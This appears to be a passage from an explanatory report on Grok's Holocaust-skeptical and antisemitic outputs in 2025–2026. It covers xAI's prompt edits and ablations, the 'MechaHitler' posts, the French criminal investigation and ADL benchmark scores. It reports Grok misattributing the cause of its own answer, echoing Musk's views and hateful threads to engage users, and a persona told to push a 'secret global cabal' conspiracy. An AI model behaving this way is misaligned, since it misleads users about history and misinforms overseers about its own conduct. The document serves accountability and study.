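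Training is the least likely immediate cause. A retrained model would probably not doubt the death toll on Thursday and accept it on Friday unless xAI had switched models in between. The New York Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers to the political questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. xAI's known training guidelines do not point toward Holocaust skepticism either. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that, in documents seen by Business Insider, xAI told data labelers to mark "woke ideology" but also to avoid racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. Training still matters indirectly, because it determines how a model responds when told to be extremely skeptical. A better-trained model would not have treated that instruction as a reason to doubt the Holocaust death toll.

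The most likely explanation is therefore the standing prompt combined with chance or an unhelpful thread. The edit of 14 May is a possible but less likely cause. xAI could test this by asking Grok 3 the same question several hundred times under each version of the prompt and counting the skeptical answers. If the standing prompt was responsible, Grok blamed the wrong text in its follow-up posts, and restoring the earlier prompt brought back the cause.

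## What followed, from July 2025 to December 2026

On 4 July 2025, seven weeks after xAI first published its prompts, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days, the reply bot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a letter to Musk posted on a U.S. Senate website, members of Congress wrote that it had also repeated, more than 100 times in an hour, a trope that neo-Nazis use to dehumanize Jews.

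### What the published prompts showed in July

The published prompts were useful at first because GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file. Outsiders could see that xAI had added two instructions to the reply bot's prompt. One told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and the other told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Outsiders could also see that xAI removed the second instruction after the posts. In a 10 July entry collected in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Simon Willison guessed that these lines had caused the problem.

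Two days later the @grok account posted a different explanation. It used "we" to describe experiments that only xAI's staff could have run, so it reads as a company statement, unlike Grok's follow-up posts in May. xAI had run "ablations", removing parts of the instructions to see which of them caused the bad answers, and had identified three lines. The first told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage users, and to go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

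Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people and found that it had never been there. Anyone who had blamed the "politically incorrect" line had therefore seen only some of Grok's instructions and, if xAI's account is right, not the ones responsible.

Willison proposed that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because copying the files by hand was "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic updates would also record unapproved edits. If xAI had used such a system in May, and the 14 May change had gone through it, the wording of that change and the time of its removal would be public.

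The July posts are also relevant to the Holocaust reply because Willison attributes them to Grok 3, the model in use in May. xAI found that Grok took its lead from earlier posts in a thread, which makes it more plausible that an unhelpful thread contributed to the May answer. The parallel is limited because the reply bot's prompt of 16 May did not contain the July lines. Experiments like xAI's, run on the May prompts, could settle the cause of the Holocaust reply, but xAI has not reported any.

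Ian Bicking, a software developer whom Willison quoted, thought it credulous to blame a prompt. He argued that a small change of wording could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so even if the prompt had triggered the posts, xAI must have been less careful about the safety of the model itself. The same objection applies to the May reply.

On 15 July xAI reported two faults in its new model, Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This fault shows how a chatbot that searches the web can pick up its own earlier failures. When users asked what it thought about something, the model looked up what Musk or xAI had said and matched its answer to that. xAI added one instruction requiring "independent analysis" and another telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its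 own identity. This time it posted both changes on GitHub.

### The letter from Congress

Fourteen senators and two representatives signed a letter to Musk dated 21 July 2025. All were Democrats except Senator James Lankford and Representative Christopher Smith. The signers asked for written answers by 11 August on how xAI kept antisemitic material out of its training data, what tests it ran before updating Grok, and whether those tests covered antisemitism and violence against Jews.

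In two of their questions, the lawmakers asked whether xAI had followed a different process when Grok "was updated" on 14 May and "subsequently engaged in Holocaust denial", and whether the evaluation beforehand had shown any sign of antisemitism. Both questions imply that the change was an ordinary release. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process. If so, there may have been no evaluation to report on.

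The lawmakers thought xAI's statement explained Grok's Holocaust answer, so they did not ask whether the edit was still in the prompt when Grok gave that answer on the morning of 15 May or, if it was not, what had caused the answer. They did ask which of the promised checks on prompt changes xAI had put in place, but it is unclear whether xAI ever replied.

Another question was whether xAI planned versions of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" version, in which antisemitic comments would count as "a feature rather than a bug". 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several personas, including a conspiracy persona explicitly told to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. The phrase does not mention Jews, but antisemites have long claimed that Jews secretly control the world.

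### The state of the repository

These personas are missing from the list of Grok prompt files that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025. The institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts used across its Grok products. It found files for Grok 4 on the website and X, Grok 3, the button that explains posts, the reply bot, and text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers.

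Updates had already become rare. In the autumn of 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the repository was last updated on 2 September, while another project listed there had been updated on 24 October. The repository had 46 open issues raised by the public and 25 open proposed changes. The *grok-prompts* entry on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, listed the last change as "6 months ago" as of 31 May 2026, or around the end of November 2025, and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive".

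In spring 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published its chat products' prompts (the post is collected in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). Willison had followed xAI's repository closely the year before, so the post probably left xAI out because the repository had not been kept up to date, not by oversight. It is unclear whether xAI resumed updates in the second half of 2026. If it did not, its published prompts were about a year out of date by December.

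### The Auschwitz post of November 2025

On 17 November 2025, Grok claimed in a French post on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and had ventilation suited to this purpose "rather than … mass executions". The post had a million views and was still visible at 18:00 GMT on 19 November, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, an AFP report published by Justice Info.

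Holocaust deniers have long made this claim. The SS used Zyklon B to murder people in gas chambers at Auschwitz, where more than a million people, most of them Jews, died. The claim can seem plausible because Zyklon B was sold as a pesticide and the SS also used it against lice. Grok had not gone this far in May, when it questioned the death toll but accepted that the genocide happened. Denying the purpose of the gas chambers is clearly denial, rather than distortion, under the international definition.

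The Auschwitz Memorial highlighted the exchange on X and said Grok's answer distorted historical fact and broke the platform's rules. The French Human Rights League and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme said they would file complaints for "disputing crimes against humanity".

Grok then reversed itself, as it had in May. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) reports that in later posts Grok called the answer wrong, said it had been deleted, and cited the evidence for mass murder with Zyklon B. Neither AFP nor Davies reported xAI claiming that someone had tampered with the prompt. Because xAI had released a new model and changed its prompts since May, the answer does not show what caused the May reply, but it does show that Grok could produce a worse one six months after the edit Grok had blamed.

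### The Paris investigation

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit was already investigating X when Grok wrote about Auschwitz. AFP dated the start of the investigation to July 2025, but *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) and Davies put it in January. The investigation initially concerned whether X had manipulated its algorithm and fraudulently extracted data. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and on 19 November the prosecutor's office told AFP that it had added Grok's "Holocaust-denying comments" to the case and that "the functioning of the AI will be analysed".

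The investigation began about four months before Grok's May reply, and prosecutors added Holocaust denial to it in the week of the French post about Auschwitz. Nothing in the reports suggests that they were looking into Grok's English answer about the death toll. Davies' summary reads as though denial had been among the allegations since early 2025, which makes it easy to connect the case with the May reply. Noude places the addition after the search of X's offices, more than two months too late.

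Gendarmes searched those Paris offices on 3 February 2026, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Musk called the search a "political attack", and X also called the proceedings political. The prosecutor's office said it would leave X and communicate through LinkedIn and Instagram. By then Grok had also caused an international scandal by producing sexualized images of people without their consent. The investigation came to cover such deepfakes and suspected complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images.

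The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. Her summons presumably concerned the older parts of the case, because she had left the company in July 2025, before the Auschwitz post and the deepfake scandal.

On 7 May 2026 the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). French law reserves this status for suspects against whom there is serious evidence, but it does not mean that they will stand trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant. The case was already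 criminal, although Davies described this step as an escalation to a criminal probe. OECD's *French Authorities Investigate Grok AI for Holocaust Denial Content on X* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, had called it a criminal investigation the previous November.

Most recently, Noude reported on 28 August 2026 that the head of the cybercrime unit, Johanna Brousse, had called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book, *Cybercombattante*, due out on 2 September. The prosecutor's office had requested this in May, so the judges had evidently not yet granted it. Musk has denied the initial accusations and called the investigation "politically motivated". No court has ruled on whether a company or its owner can be guilty of Holocaust denial because of something a chatbot wrote.

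### Tests of Grok and its rivals

The largest test is the AI Index of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The researchers covered 37 topics in three areas: anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. They used five formats, namely survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, summaries of documents and interpretation of images. People and AI systems then graded the answers on whether the model had recognized a false or harmful theory and countered it. JNS, a Jewish news agency, gave the overall scores out of 100:

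| Chatbot | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The scores cover anti-Zionist and extremist material as well as Holocaust denial and other traditional anti-Jewish themes, on which the models tended to do better. Grok's score of 21 is therefore not a measure of how often it is right about the Holocaust. Its results also varied widely with the format. On survey questions, Grok had a perfect score for anti-Jewish bias and a nearly perfect one for anti-Zionist bias, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford'*. It scored zero on 5 of the 15 combinations of area and format.

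In one exercise, the researchers gave the models an article that denied the Holocaust and asked for a summary and talking points in support of it. A model scored well if it refused and explained why, and badly if it complied. Of the formats tested, the six models scored lowest on summaries on average. A chatbot can give the correct death toll when asked directly and still help to argue against it. This matters for a bot that replies in threads on X, where the user or an earlier poster often supplies the false claim.

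Chatbots' answers can also vary with the language of the question. *Silicon Valley’s Language Models Don’t Debunk Persian Language Antisemitism, Report Says* (Pierre, 2026) describes a smaller test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian, which the ADL reported on in July 2026. The researchers put eight prompts to each chatbot ten times in each language, which makes 640 answers, though Pierre gives the total as 800. In English the chatbots consistently rejected antisemitic ideas, but in Persian they often softened the rejection or missed the antisemitism. Grok cited unvetted X accounts as authorities, including a Star Trek fan account and an apparent impersonator of Iran's supreme leader. The test was about antisemitism and the Iran war rather than Holocaust denial, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that answers correctly in English will do so in French.

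Researchers have started to define what should count as a failure. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a test of historical revisionism in general, fails a model for denial if it leaves out that an atrocity happened or how severe it was. Grok's May reply might well have passed that rule, because it mentioned genocide and called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. A stricter rule for tasks such as writing speeches fails a model if it describes a revisionist claim approvingly without making clear that the claim is false.

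*High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how AI applications describe wartime atrocities in Ukraine, including the Holocaust, warns that moralizing can lend a chatbot an authority it does not have, though the audit treats factual distortion as the more serious problem. Grok's May 2025 reply did both, ending a misleading answer about the evidence with an unequivocal condemnation of genocide.

All of these are snapshots, but a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has begun to track how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT answer questions about the Holocaust over time, according to UCLA's *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant*. The team will also study how Holocaust misinformation spreads on X, Instagram, Reddit and 4chan. The announcement gave no results. Repeated questioning is more likely to catch a fault like the one in May, which had apparently gone by the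 next day.
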